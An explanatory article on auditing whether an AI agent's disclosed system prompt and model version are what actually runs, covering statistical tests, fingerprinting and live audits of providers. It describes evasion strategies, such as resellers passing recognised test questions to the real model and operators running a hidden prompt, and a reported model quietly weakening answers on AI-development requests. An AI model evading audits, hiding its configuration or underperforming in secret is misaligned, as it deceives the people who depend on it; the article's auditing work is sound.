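# Verifying that a claimed system prompt and model version are what actually runs

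## What is claimed, and what a check must establish

An agent is software that acts for a company, using a language model to choose what to say and do. The company often rents the model from a provider over a network, and it writes the model's standing instructions, called the system prompt. Customers and other companies' agents that deal with the agent see only its messages and actions. Verifying the system prompt and model version means getting evidence, from outside, that the instructions and model the company describes are the ones that produced those messages and actions.

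Suppose a pump maker's agent and a hospital chain's agent are about to agree on an order. The pump maker shows the hospital its agent's system prompt, the instructions the model receives before the other side's messages. One line reads "never withdraw an offer once the buyer has accepted it". The pump maker also names the model, `deepseek-flash`. The hospital is willing to pay in advance if all this is true. But it has only a text file and a name, and an agent with quite different instructions could send the same opening messages.

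### How a reply comes about

The pump maker's software first gathers the model's input: the system prompt, the conversation so far, any documents it has looked up, and the results of any tools it has used. A chat template then turns this into one string, with markers for where each party's turn begins. (For its V4 Pro model, DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that publishes its models' weights, supplies a folder of Python scripts in place of the usual template file.) The model's weights, which are many billions of learned numbers, are applied to the string to give a probability for every possible next token. A token is a word or a piece of one. Sampling settings govern how the serving software picks from these tokens. At temperature 0 it takes the likeliest one, and at higher temperatures it draws at random. The chosen token joins the string and the calculation runs again. In a reasoning mode,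 the model first generates working that the customer often doesn't see. DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) lists three effort levels for this in the V4 models: low, high and max.

The reply y is a random draw from P(y | T(s, a, u); W, c), where W is the weights, s the system prompt, u the other side's messages, a any further text that someone adds, T the template, and c the remaining settings, such as temperature, reasoning mode and numerical precision. The serving configuration is everything the provider sets except the identity of W.

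In *From Models to Services*, a survey of 120 security studies of hosted models, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out that the operator's instructions, the user's input and third-party text all reach the model as tokens in the same sequence, and that nothing in current models enforces their ranking. An extra sentence next to the published system prompt can therefore influence the model as much as the prompt itself.

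### What a model name leaves open

An endpoint is a network address where a provider serves one named model. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a proposal for proving what a provider ran, lists many things that can differ behind an endpoint: a smaller model when the servers are busy, a copy of the weights at lower precision, skipped layers, a shortened context, a cheaper system prompt, less reasoning, or a stored answer to someone's similar earlier question. The endpoint's name rules out none of these. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) describes model names as "claims rather than cryptographic attestations".

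A model name can mislead users even when every provider is honest. On July 31, 2026, DeepSeek put newly trained weights behind the existing name `deepseek-v4-flash`, with the same architecture and size as before. Tencent Cloud postponed the upgrade and kept serving the preview weights under the identical name. The name then referred to two different models, depending on the host, although both companies had announced what they were doing. In September, DeepSeek retired V4 Flash and pointed its name at V4.1 Flash, which has a different architecture. In its launch notice, DeepSeek (2026) also said it would send every request for the larger V4 Pro to V4.1 Flash from September 14, but it dropped that plan "in response to user demand" and continued to serve V4 Pro under its own name.

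The pump maker's `deepseek-flash` has also changed since it was introduced with V4.1 Flash in September. DeepSeek moved the name to new weights on October 17. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, a guide to running the model on the vLLM serving software, records that only the weights changed, while DeepSeek's reported score on the Terminal-Bench 4.0 test of agents rose from 31.2 to 42.3. A hospital that studied the agent in September would have been dealing with a noticeably different one in November, under the same name and quite possibly the same prompt.

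Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sends some requests to a different model depending on their topic. Classifiers (smaller AI systems) screen requests to its Fable 5 model, released in June 2026. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that blocked biology and chemistry requests currently go to Opus 5 and offensive cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's own apps, the switch is on by default, and the user sees a notice and a label on the answer. Companies that use the model through the programming interface (API) have to turn it on, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, and each response then includes a field with the name of the model that produced it. After such a fallback, later requests in the same conversation can go straight to the substitute for about an hour.

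All of this is done openly, but the hospital would still not know which model wrote a reply. The pump maker receives the field with the model's name and need not pass it on. The classifiers screen everything the model processes, including files and search results, so an attachment from the hospital could set off the switch. A pump maker who had chosen Fable 5 and truthfully said so could then send a reply that Opus 4.8 wrote.

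Conversely, two names can refer to the same weights. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms that Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so confirming that the weights match doesn't guarantee the same behaviour.

### Four claims

When the pump maker shows its prompt and names its model, the hospital is being asked to believe four separate things:

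1. The named weights are in use, unaltered.
2. The disclosed system prompt is in the input, complete.
3. Nobody has added anything else that changes what the agent does.
4. All this holds for the very reply the hospital is reading.

Any one of these claims can be false while the others are true. An operator can run the true weights and the true prompt but append the line "offers above $2 million are not binding". Or the endpoint can be as described, but a particular reply came from a cache or from a different model that handles one request in five. The claim that nothing was added is probably the hardest to support, because showing that the input contains the stated text doesn't show that it contains nothing else.

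Most of the technical literature addresses something narrower. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, express a provider's honesty as a statistical hypothesis, P_actual(y | x) = P_spec(y | x) for all prompts x from some distribution, meaning that the service's answers have the same probabilities as the specified model's. Zhou and colleagues allow a tolerance, ε. They require D(S(x), M\*(x)) ≤ ε for every x in the customer's workload, where S is the service, M\* is the model in the contract, and D measures the distance between their output distributions, hidden reasoning included. They also require a correct bill. Both definitions concern the output for a known x, so the pump maker's provider could satisfy both while the pump maker sent it a prompt the hospital had never seen.

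*FlashProve-Next* sets a target closer to the hospital's needs. The provider must prove that a computation with the committed weights, hidden prompts and sampling rule generated this visible response to this request. But the design does not reveal the hidden prompts, so an outsider would learn only that the run matched the provider's commitments. The outsider would still have to see the committed text to know whether it contained a line about $2 million.

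### Three suspects

Most studies suspect resellers, companies that serve somebody else's model, of substitution to save money. Substitution means serving a model other than the one claimed, or an altered version of it. Cai and colleagues give the example of replacing the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 with the 70-billion-parameter version, or of quantizing the weights, which means storing them with fewer digits. They add that a provider may also reroute requests merely to balance load. Substitution does seem to happen. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2024 audit in which 11 of 31 endpoints gave outputs that differed from those of the published weights. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) grades such resellers by effort. The laziest substitutes silently, regardless of what customers send. A more careful one recognises published test questions and passes those to the real model, and the most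 ambitious tries to imitate the real model's spread of answers.

An auditor checking a reseller can usually find a reference model, a trusted copy or endpoint to compare with, but this is often the developer's own service, which doesn't help if the developer is the suspect. When the weights are secret, as Zhou and colleagues note, an auditor can only compare the service with its own past answers, which would show a change but not whether the model was ever the one described. This concern has arisen in practice. The day after Fable 5's release, Fortune (2026) reported that, according to a paragraph in its 319-page system card (the developer's safety documentation), the model would quietly give weaker answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development. Anthropic had therefore disclosed the practice in general, but users could not have told which of their own answers it affected. After researchers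 objected, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that flagged requests would fall back visibly to Opus 4.8.

The agent's operator, here the pump maker, could also deceive the hospital. It writes the system prompt and assembles the input, so it can show one prompt and run another, or run the prompt it showed until large sums are at stake and then switch. It has a motive to do so because it stands to gain from the deal. Security research has studied dishonest operators much less than dishonest providers. Zhou and colleagues define six classes of adversary, none of which is an operator that misdescribes its own agent to a third party. The typical audit serves a paying customer who knows the prompt and doubts the provider. The hospital isn't the provider's customer, and the provider may be its best source of evidence, because it received the prompt that the pump maker actually sent. The hospital loses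 that source if the pump maker runs an open-weight model on its own machines.

### Why a false listing matters to a reader of source

Game theorists have studied agents that read each other's source code for some decades. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose each player instead submits a program that receives the other's source code. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes the simplest program that helps, which cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. Two copies cooperate, and neither player gains by submitting something else, since the other program would then defect. This stable outcome is called a program equilibrium (a later section sets out the formal game). Cooper and colleagues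 suggest that the programs could be prompts interpreted by language models. But the rules of the game guarantee that the source a player reads is the source that runs, and the hospital has no such guarantee. A player who displays the cooperative program but runs "defect" gets the full gain from defecting. Honest players can also fail to cooperate, because two slightly different versions of the program defect against each other. If the model counts as part of the program, a change of weights like DeepSeek's in October changes the program even when the prompt stays the same.

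### Why the same request gives different answers

Even someone who has the weights and the prompt usually can't reproduce the provider's text by running the same input, even when the provider is honest and the temperature is 0. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order of additions affects the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes to 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes to 0.1. A server handles many customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the chip splits up its sums, so one customer's answer depends on how busy the server is.

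In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the lab gave an open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". One near-tie is enough to make answers diverge, since every later token depends on the earlier ones. When the lab rewrote the low-level routines to add numbers in a fixed order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. The rewritten routines were slower. In a test with a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42.

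So reproducible serving is possible, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes building it into SGLang, another open-source serving program. But a provider has to choose to use it, and the same calculation can still give different results on another chip or software version. When outputs can't be reproduced exactly, a check needs a tolerance, such as Zhou and colleagues' ε. That tolerance can also let a provider cheat by running quantized weights, because they too change the outputs only slightly.

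### Kinds of evidence

When Cai and colleagues asked models what they were, as the hospital could ask its agent, the models often gave their family name and developer but answered questions about size or precision correctly less than 5% of the time. A system prompt containing the words "You are LLaMA" also made other companies' models much harder to identify.

Better behavioural tests put many questions to the endpoint and compare the answers statistically with those of a reference model, which requires nobody's permission. Zhou and colleagues evaluated 50 defences, and the only one against substitution that a customer can run alone is of this type. Such a test detects a difference, which may come from the weights, the prompt or the settings. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) warns that prompts injected by a provider can distort the text enough for a test to conclude wrongly that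 an honest provider isn't serving the claimed model. *CertClaim* (2026) raises the same problem with tests that use only one configuration of the claimed model as their reference.

Recomputation and cryptographic proof both check a particular reply. In recomputation, someone with access to the weights repeats the calculation and checks that the results agree within a tolerance. In cryptographic proof, the provider supplies a proof that it did the calculation as promised. Hardware signatures depend on a trusted execution environment, an area of a processor that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The processor signs a short digest of the software loaded there, and a remote party checks the signed digest against the software it expected.

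Zhou and colleagues found that a customer cannot adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware methods alone, because the provider has to build them into its service. The hospital needs the provider to produce the evidence and also needs the pump maker to hand it over, but the pump maker is the party it has most reason to doubt in this deal.

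## Comparing an endpoint's answers with those of the claimed model

An auditor can put the same questions to the suspect endpoint and to a reference model. Because the same model's answers vary from run to run, the auditor tests whether both sets of answers could have come from the same probability distribution, rather than whether the texts are identical. Statisticians call this a two-sample problem.

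The null hypothesis is that the two distributions are the same for every prompt in the audit, as in Cai and colleagues' definition of an honest provider. The auditor reduces the two samples to one number that grows with the difference between them, then calculates the p-value, which is how often an honest endpoint would produce a number at least that large. The endpoint fails if the p-value is below a level the auditor chose beforehand, usually 0.05. At 0.05, the auditor falsely accuses about one honest endpoint in twenty. The power of a test is the probability that it detects an endpoint whose distribution differs.

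Long answers make the comparison hard. Llama 3 chooses each token from a vocabulary of 128,256, so there are 128,256 to the 50th power possible 50-token answers, and two samples of a few hundred answers from the same model may have no answers in common. The tests differ mainly in how they turn answers into something that repeats often enough to compare.

### Model Equality Testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare answers position by position. Take two answers to the same prompt, line them up, and count the positions at which they have the same token. This count is the Hamming kernel, k. (The Hamming distance between two strings is the number of positions at which they differ.) Averages of k over pairs of answers then give the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

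MMD = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)]

Here y and y′ are answers from the reference, and z and z′ are answers from the suspect endpoint. Suppose that, on average, two reference answers agree at 12 of 50 positions, two suspect answers also agree at 12, but a reference answer and a suspect answer agree at only 9. The discrepancy is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If the endpoint were running the claimed model, mixed pairs would agree about as often as the others, and the discrepancy would be close to 0.

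Even if the endpoint runs the claimed model, the discrepancy will rarely be exactly 0, because samples vary. The auditor can use a permutation test to find out how large a discrepancy chance alone produces. The auditor pools all the answers, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes, recalculates the discrepancy, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. If both sets of answers come from the same model, the labels "reference" and "suspect" are interchangeable, so the real split should give a discrepancy similar to those of the random splits. If only 8 of the 1,000 random splits give a discrepancy at least as large as the real one, the p-value is about 0.008. In most of their experiments, Gao and colleagues instead drew many fresh pairs of samples from the reference model, which serves the same purpose but needs more answers.

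The prompts were 25 snippets of Wikipedia in five languages, which the model had to continue for up to 50 tokens at temperature 1. With ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked copies of five open-weight models. (A watermark is a statistical pattern in word choice that lets a provider recognise its own output.) The test could also detect, with more than 50% power, a copy of Llama 3 8B fine-tuned for one pass on 1,000 examples, even when those examples were code and the test prompts were Wikipedia text.

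Commercial endpoints usually return text rather than tokens, so an audit of a live service has to compare characters, which lowers the test's statistical power. With Llama 3.1 8B as the claimed model, the character version always detected a 4-bit copy and models from other developers. It detected the older Llama 3 8B 76% of the time and the larger Llama 3.1 70B 75% of the time. It detected an 8-bit copy only 7% of the time, barely above the 5% rate at which honest endpoints would fail.

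The method needs only text from the tested endpoint and from a reference, which can be a copy of the weights on the auditor's machine or another endpoint that the auditor trusts. But it needs several answers to each prompt, and a provider could notice a customer who sends each prompt ten times.

### Ranking one answer among a hundred

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which the auditor sends each prompt to the endpoint only once. The auditor runs the reference model on their own machine to generate 100 answers to each prompt.

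The auditor then scores all 101 answers by how unlikely their tokens are under the reference model. At each position, the model's probabilities rank every token in the vocabulary, starting at 1 for the most likely. An answer's score is the average logarithm of its tokens' ranks, so an answer made up entirely of rank-1 tokens scores 0. Zhu and colleagues tried five scores, including plain probability, and this one separated models best.

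The auditor then ranks the endpoint's answer among the hundred. If it scores higher than 73 of them and ties with 4, the auditor picks a number r at random between 0.73 and 0.77. If the endpoint runs what the provider claims, its answer is one more draw from the same distribution and is equally likely to land anywhere in the order, so over many prompts the values of r should spread evenly between 0 and 1. A substitute would push them towards 1 if it often picked tokens that are unlikely under the reference, and towards 0 if it kept to highly likely ones.

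The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how uneven they are. With n prompts and the values sorted from smallest to largest, it is

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎]²

For 100 prompts, the evenly spaced reference values are 0.005, 0.015 and so on up to 0.995, and the formula sums the squared differences between them and the actual values.

Zhu and colleagues assumed that a provider might send only some of its requests to the substitute. They varied that share from none to all and averaged each test's statistical power over the whole range. An average near 1 would mean that a test detects even small shares. Their rank test and Model Equality Testing each used 100 requests to the endpoint. Against 4-bit copies, the rank test averaged 0.39 for Gemma 2 9B, 0.59 for Mistral 7B and 0.64 for Llama 3.2 3B, while Model Equality Testing averaged 0.21, 0.50 and 0.63. Neither test reliably detected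 8-bit copies of Gemma and Mistral, with all averages below 0.1. With 100 requests, either test is therefore unlikely to catch a provider that halves the precision from 16 bits to 8.

The hidden system prompts that Zhu and colleagues tried were much easier to detect, and the rank test averaged 0.86 to 0.90 against them. These prompts were jailbreaks, texts that push a model to drop its safety training, and they change the manner of almost every answer. A line like "offers above $2 million are not binding" would probably not change answers to everyday questions, and a test made up of such questions would then miss it.

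The rank test is also less sensitive to trivial differences in format. Mistral 7B on Hugging Face's inference service failed Model Equality Testing in every trial but failed the rank test in only 19%. The service had been leaving out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every later character by one position. When Zhu and colleagues put the space back, the failure rate on Model Equality Testing dropped to 21%.

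The auditor must have the model's weights, since the ranks come from the model's own probabilities. This rules out closed models such as Claude and GPT-6. Testing 100 prompts also requires generating 10,000 answers locally. Both tests lose statistical power once the auditor allows for the settings that honest providers use. With that allowance, neither test in *API-TAIL* (2026) ever detected a provider that used a different model for 10% of 200 requests.

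### Fingerprints from one-word answers

If every answer is a single word, answers repeat and the auditor can count them. These counts can help tell models apart because language models are bad at choosing at random, and each has its own biases. For *One Token Is Enough*, Tomáš Bruckner asked models to name a random number between 1 and 100. Qwen3-Max answered 42 in all 30 attempts. Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47, Llama 3.3 favoured 53, and GPT-4o moved between 42, 37 and 57. The full test used ten such tasks, including picking a letter, picking a city and flipping a coin, in each of four languages, which gave 40 distributions of answers for each of 165 models.

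To compare two distributions p and q, Bruckner used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far each lies from their average m = (p + q)/2:

JSD = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m)

The distance between two answer distributions is 0 when they are the same and 1 when they have no answer in common, as when one model always answers 42 and another always answers 47. The median distance was 0.075 between two halves of the same model's answers to a question and 0.489 between different models.

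An audit averages the divergence over the questions and accepts the claimed identity if the average is below a threshold. A lower threshold causes more false accusations, and a higher one misses more substitutions. At the threshold where both errors are equally common, each happened 7.3% of the time with all 40 distributions and 10.6% with eight, which take about 120 requests. Even an audit with sixteen distributions and 240 requests costs between hundredths of a cent and a few cents.

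An error rate of 7.3% is still high if most providers are honest. If 50 of 1,000 endpoints run a substitute, the auditor would catch 46 of them and wrongly accuse 69 honest ones. The real rate of false accusations is probably higher, because the honest cases in this calculation compared two halves of one collection of answers. When the reference came from a different host of the same model, an honest pair was closer than a dishonest one 88% of the time, compared with 97% when both halves came from the same collection.

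Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, asks something slightly different: which of 94 known models best explains these answers? The 96 questions are of the form "Name a smell. Reply with one word only." Most models answer "lavender", but one that says "petrichor" is likely to say it again. Parikh put each question to every model eight times and recorded the counts as that model's profile. The score of model m for a new set of answers is

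Σ ln [ (n + 0.1) / (N + 0.1V) ]

with one term for each answer. In each term, n is how often m gave this answer to this question when Parikh built the profile, N is the number of answers in the profile for that question, and V is the number of different answers that count as possible. The model with the highest total wins.

Suppose N is 8 and V is 10, and the endpoint gives a one-word answer that model A gave six times and model B once. The terms are ln(6.1/9) for A and ln(1.1/9) for B. The difference is ln(6.1/1.1), about 1.7, so this answer is about 5.5 times as likely to have come from A as from B. If B had never given the answer, the difference would be ln(6.1/0.1), about 4.1. The added 0.1, called a pseudocount, keeps that number finite. Without it, a single answer that a model had never given would rule that model out, however well the other answers fitted.

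Accuracy rises quickly with the number of questions. Guessing would be right 1.1% of the time.

| Questions | Exact model identified, one answer each | Exact model identified, two answers each |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.1% | 41.5% |
| 10 | 54.5% | 68.0% |
| 20 | 78.2% | 90.7% |
| 40 | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| 96 | 98.4% | 98.7% |

The choice of questions matters when there are few of them. Asking ten good questions twice each identified the model 81% of the time, compared with 67.5% for ten random ones. The scoring rule also matters. On forty answers, Parikh's formula was right 92% of the time and the Jensen–Shannon distance only 65%, because one answer per question is far too few to estimate a distribution.

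These figures come from answers that Parikh collected in the same runs as the profiles. A stricter check used ten models at another host, DeepInfra, under code names. With all the questions, the method identified all ten correctly, although with only ten cases its true accuracy could be as low as 69%. The method was less accurate when the model had a system prompt, even a harmless one.

A bigger limitation is that the method always names one of its 94 models. If it has no profile for the model being tested, it picks the most similar one. An endpoint's model can also be more similar to the claimed model than to any other and still differ from it, as a quantized copy would.

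### Smaller and more targeted tests

Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, return to the question of equality but keep the short answers. They use five questions, each with a fixed set of options such as letters, numbers or colours, and ask each one 50 times. For every question, a chi-squared test compares the counts with 1,000 stored answers from the reference endpoint and gives a p-value. The five p-values then go into one formula:

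T = (1/5) Σ tan[π(½ − pⱼ)], and the overall p-value is ½ − arctan(T)/π

The tangent gives very small p-values much more weight. If one question gives 0.001 and the other four give an uninformative 0.5, the overall p-value is 0.005 and the endpoint fails. A plain average would be about 0.4. The extra weight is useful because two models often answer most questions alike and differ clearly on only one.

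Miao and colleagues tested 16 models against each other. They examined four of the claimed models at different budgets, and for these, 250 requests were enough to reach the right decision more than 99.5% of the time. One of the four was `deepseek-flash`, the model that the pump maker names. Auditing it costs about $0.003, after a one-off $0.06 for the reference answers. The auditor has to collect these answers again whenever the model changes, as it did in October.

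The number of requests matters most when a provider substitutes another model only some of the time. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) presents IRIS, which prompts the endpoint for random digits or strings and uses a trained classifier to rate how typical each reply is of the claimed model. IRIS calculates how many requests it needs before the audit starts. If the two models differ clearly, this number is roughly inversely proportional to the share of requests that are substituted. In a typical case, IRIS needed about 8 requests when the share was 40% and about 64 when it was 5%. If the models answer much alike, halving the share quadruples the number of requests needed.

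All the tests that use short answers need only text from a trusted endpoint, so they work for closed models too, with the developer's own service as the reference. The hospital could easily afford such a test, but it can't reach the endpoint directly. Its questions go first to the pump maker's software, which may not pass them on to the model, and any that do reach the model arrive behind the pump maker's system prompt. It therefore wouldn't be suspicious if the purchasing agent declined to name a random colour. The hospital could open its own account with the same provider and test that, but it would learn only what the provider serves under the name `deepseek-flash`, and the pump maker's agent might be using something else.

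### What audits of live services have found

Gao and colleagues ran the 2024 audit that Zhou and colleagues cite, in which 11 of 31 endpoints failed. That summer, they tested endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models across nine hosting companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and Perplexity. Meta's weights commonly run at either 32-bit or 16-bit precision, and the test was lenient in accepting either. An endpoint failed only if its answers differed from those at both precisions, at a significance level of 0.01, in at least half of ten repeated tests. Testing the most expensive endpoint cost less than $1 per set of prompts.

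All of Perplexity's endpoints failed. The answers from its Llama 3 8B endpoint differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as the answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an entirely different model, did. Perplexity may still have been running the claimed model, because its answers varied less than they should have at the temperature the auditors requested, and a provider can cause that with its sampling settings alone.

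*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest failure rate, 45.8%. The researchers studied "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers that offer models such as GPT-5 and Gemini in countries where the developers don't sell them, often at a discount. They found 17 such services through the code of academic papers and audited three popular ones between September and December 2025, testing eight models at each. Their main tool, LLMmap, sends a model a few specially written questions and finds the nearest match among a set of known models. For 11 of the 24 endpoints, the nearest match was not the model on sale. Another three matched the right model but were unusually far from it.

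LLMmap seems fairly reliable. On six endpoints that the researchers set up themselves, it wrongly flagged honest ones 3% of the time and missed substitutions 5% of the time. But some of its matches are odd. Two of the 11 failures matched a larger model than the customer had ordered (GPT-4o instead of GPT-4o-mini, and GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-mini), a swap a reseller is unlikely to make to save money. Two endpoints sold as GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, yet scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5 on a hard mathematics competition. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a substitute can keep up with the claimed model on standard tests. It may be more likely that these endpoints ran something LLMmap had no entry for. Under either explanation they don't look like the official GPT-5, but LLMmap's identification of the substitute is less trustworthy than its finding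 that the endpoint doesn't match the claimed model.

Some endpoints that passed the fingerprint test still performed poorly. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched its own fingerprint at all three resellers, but its accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37%, compared with 84% at Google. Zhang and colleagues guess that the resellers ran the real model with its reasoning switched off or cut short.

Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) also report silent substitutions among ten commercial gateways in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*. Besides testing single answers, they held 25-turn conversations in which the model had to remember a name and a preference, partly to find gateways that switch models mid-conversation. For a negotiation like the pump maker's, such a switch is a more realistic worry than a single wrong answer.

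The most recent audit had much better results. On October 2, 2026, Parikh tested the hosts behind OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many providers. Parikh sent requests to one named provider at a time and asked all 96 questions four times. Of the 96 endpoints that gave enough data, covering 13 open-weight models, 92 matched their claimed model. A later section explains what the other four were. The audit took 36,918 requests and cost $7.20.

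Parikh also compared each endpoint's answers with those of other hosts of the same model, and 22 endpoints stood out. Given that result, it would be wrong to conclude that substitution fell from 46% to 4% in a year.

| Audit | Period | Endpoints | What counted as a failure | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Summer 2024 | 31, at nine hosts of Llama models | Answers differ from those of Meta's weights | 11 (35%) |
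| Zhang and colleagues | September to December 2025 | 24, at three unofficial resellers | Nearest known model is not the claimed one | 11 (46%) |
| Parikh | October 2, 2026 | 96, on OpenRouter | Nearest known model is not the claimed one | 4 (4%) |
| Parikh, same answers | October 2, 2026 | 96, on OpenRouter | Answers differ from those of other hosts | 22 (23%) |

The last two rows use the same answers from the same day. Eighteen endpoints were nearest to the claimed model but measurably different from other copies of it. One harmless cause is a difference in reasoning mode. Of the 15 endpoints for DeepSeek V4 Flash, 11 reasoned on nearly every request and three never did.

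A sensitive enough test can distinguish almost any two hosts of the same model. Zhang, Zhang and Qin could tell apart 14 of 15 pairs of providers serving the same open-weight model, and attributed the differences to quantization and low-level software. Bruckner used a stricter criterion and counted 10 of 34 pairs as far apart. Results also depend on the prompts. When Zhang and colleagues applied Model Equality Testing to their 24 endpoints, 11 failed on competition mathematics and 16 on graduate-level science questions.

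The audits also covered different kinds of seller. Zhang and colleagues picked resellers that hide where their answers come from, and they decline to generalise even to the other 14 services on their list. OpenRouter names the host behind each endpoint, and its hosts in 2024 included some of the largest cloud companies. A customer choosing a provider can conclude from these figures that unofficial resellers are much riskier than named hosts, but cannot use them to estimate the size of the difference.

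## Honest providers that fail the tests and dishonest ones that pass

An honest endpoint can fail these tests because the provider adds text to every request. To measure how often this happens, Wang and colleagues took five open-weight models of one to two billion parameters and changed only the system message. They used a single space, the sentence "You are a helpful assistant.", and a customer-service prompt of about 50 tokens. They compared each version with the same model running without a system message, so every failure was a false positive.

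| Test | Single space | One sentence | 50-token prompt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 10 of 15 |
| Rank test | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 8 of 15 |
| LLMmap, adapted | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 15 |
| Tool-choice test | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 15 |

Fifteen cases from five very small models are too few to give precise rates, but Miao and colleagues found the same problem in large commercial models, using their test with one-word answers. They changed the settings of four honest endpoints and repeated the audit 100 times for each change. `deepseek-flash` failed at least 99 of 100 audits when told to answer in lowercase or in JSON. Claude Sonnet 5.5 failed at most 31 of 100 after minor changes such as a neutral system prompt. GPT-6 Sol failed every audit after any of the larger changes, which included giving it a neutral persona.

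Some of the 11 endpoints that failed Gao and colleagues' 2024 audit may therefore have been running Meta's weights with a few extra words added to the start of the prompt.

### Which tool the model picks

An agent acts by calling tools. The model outputs a function name, such as `create_event`, along with the details, and the surrounding software runs the function. Wang and colleagues' own test records only which tool the model calls, not its wording. In one of the 20 tasks, the request is "Schedule a team sync for Thursday at 2pm" and the model can call `create_event`, `schedule_meeting`, `add_event` or `book_calendar_event`, all with identical descriptions. Any of them would work, so the choice depends on the model's tendencies. The auditor gives each task 50 times to the endpoint and 50 times to the reference, shuffling the tools each time so that a tendency to pick the first one doesn't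 favor any particular tool.

For each combination of task and tool, let φ be its share of all 1,000 answers. The test statistic is the sum of squared differences between the reference's shares and the suspect's:

T = Σ (φ_ref − φ_sus)²

Suppose in the calendar task the reference picks `create_event` 40 times and `schedule_meeting` 10 times, while the suspect picks them 20 and 30 times. The shares are 0.04 and 0.01 for the reference and 0.02 and 0.03 for the suspect, so this task adds 0.02² + 0.02² = 0.0008 to T. Over all 20 tasks, T was typically about 0.0015 between open-weight models from different families. A permutation test within each task shows how large T can get by chance. The whole audit costs less than $1.

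A system prompt can change how a model phrases its answers without changing which calendar function it prefers. Developers now train tool use into the weights, and Wang and colleagues found signs that the resulting preferences persist through fine-tuning. Hermes 3 is a fine-tuning recipe that its makers applied to several base models, and each Hermes model tested still chose tools more like its own base model than like the other Hermes models. The preferences also don't depend only on familiar names. When the researchers replaced every tool name with a random string, the test still distinguished all 66 pairs of models. The test is also harder to disturb because it discards a lot of information. Rephrasing a whole paragraph doesn't change the result if the model calls the same function.

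The one false accusation in the table came from Gemma 3 1B, which formatted its tool calls differently under the customer-service prompt. Wang and colleagues also tried a system prompt with a tool-calling protocol, like those that agent software adds. This made two of six honest models fail, compared with four under Model Equality Testing and all six under the rank test. An operator like the pump maker would normally add such a prompt, so the rate of false accusations for real agents is probably higher than 1 in 15.

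A test that is insensitive to wording can also miss quantization. 8-bit copies of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B passed all three tests. The 4-bit copies both failed the two text-based tests, but only the Llama copy failed the tool-choice test.

Of nine live endpoints on OpenRouter, seven passed the tool-choice test, two passed the rank test and one passed Model Equality Testing. Five reported more input tokens than the researchers sent, which suggests that the provider had added text. Four of these five passed the tool-choice test, but none passed Model Equality Testing. These results fit the controlled experiment, but nobody outside the providers knows which weights they were running.

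### Making the configurations part of the claim

*CertClaim*, a November 2026 study by Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the AI company StepFun, examines services that sell coding agents. It argues that older tests produce false accusations because they test the wrong hypothesis. A provider that advertises Qwen3.5-27B hasn't promised to run it with reasoning switched on and no system prompt, yet the older tests compare it with one such setup. *CertClaim* instead defines the claim as a pair (M, G), where M is the model and G is a list of permitted configurations. Each configuration fixes the sampling settings, the reasoning mode, any text the provider adds, and the numerical precision. In the experiments, the lists had six to nine entries, drawn from public information such as the developer's recommended settings.

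The auditor first runs the real model on coding tasks in every permitted configuration. The suspect service then gets tasks of the same kind, through agent software that the auditor controls. The auditor scores how the agent goes about the work, for example how it moves between reading, editing and testing, and how many calls it makes. Separately, the auditor sends short probes like those in the previous section. For every configuration g, permutation tests give one p-value for the agent's behaviour, p_in, and the E kinds of probe give one each. The combined value is

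p_g = min{1, (1 + E) × min(p_in, p₁, …, p_E)}

and the auditor rejects the claim only if p_g ≤ 0.05 for every g in the list.

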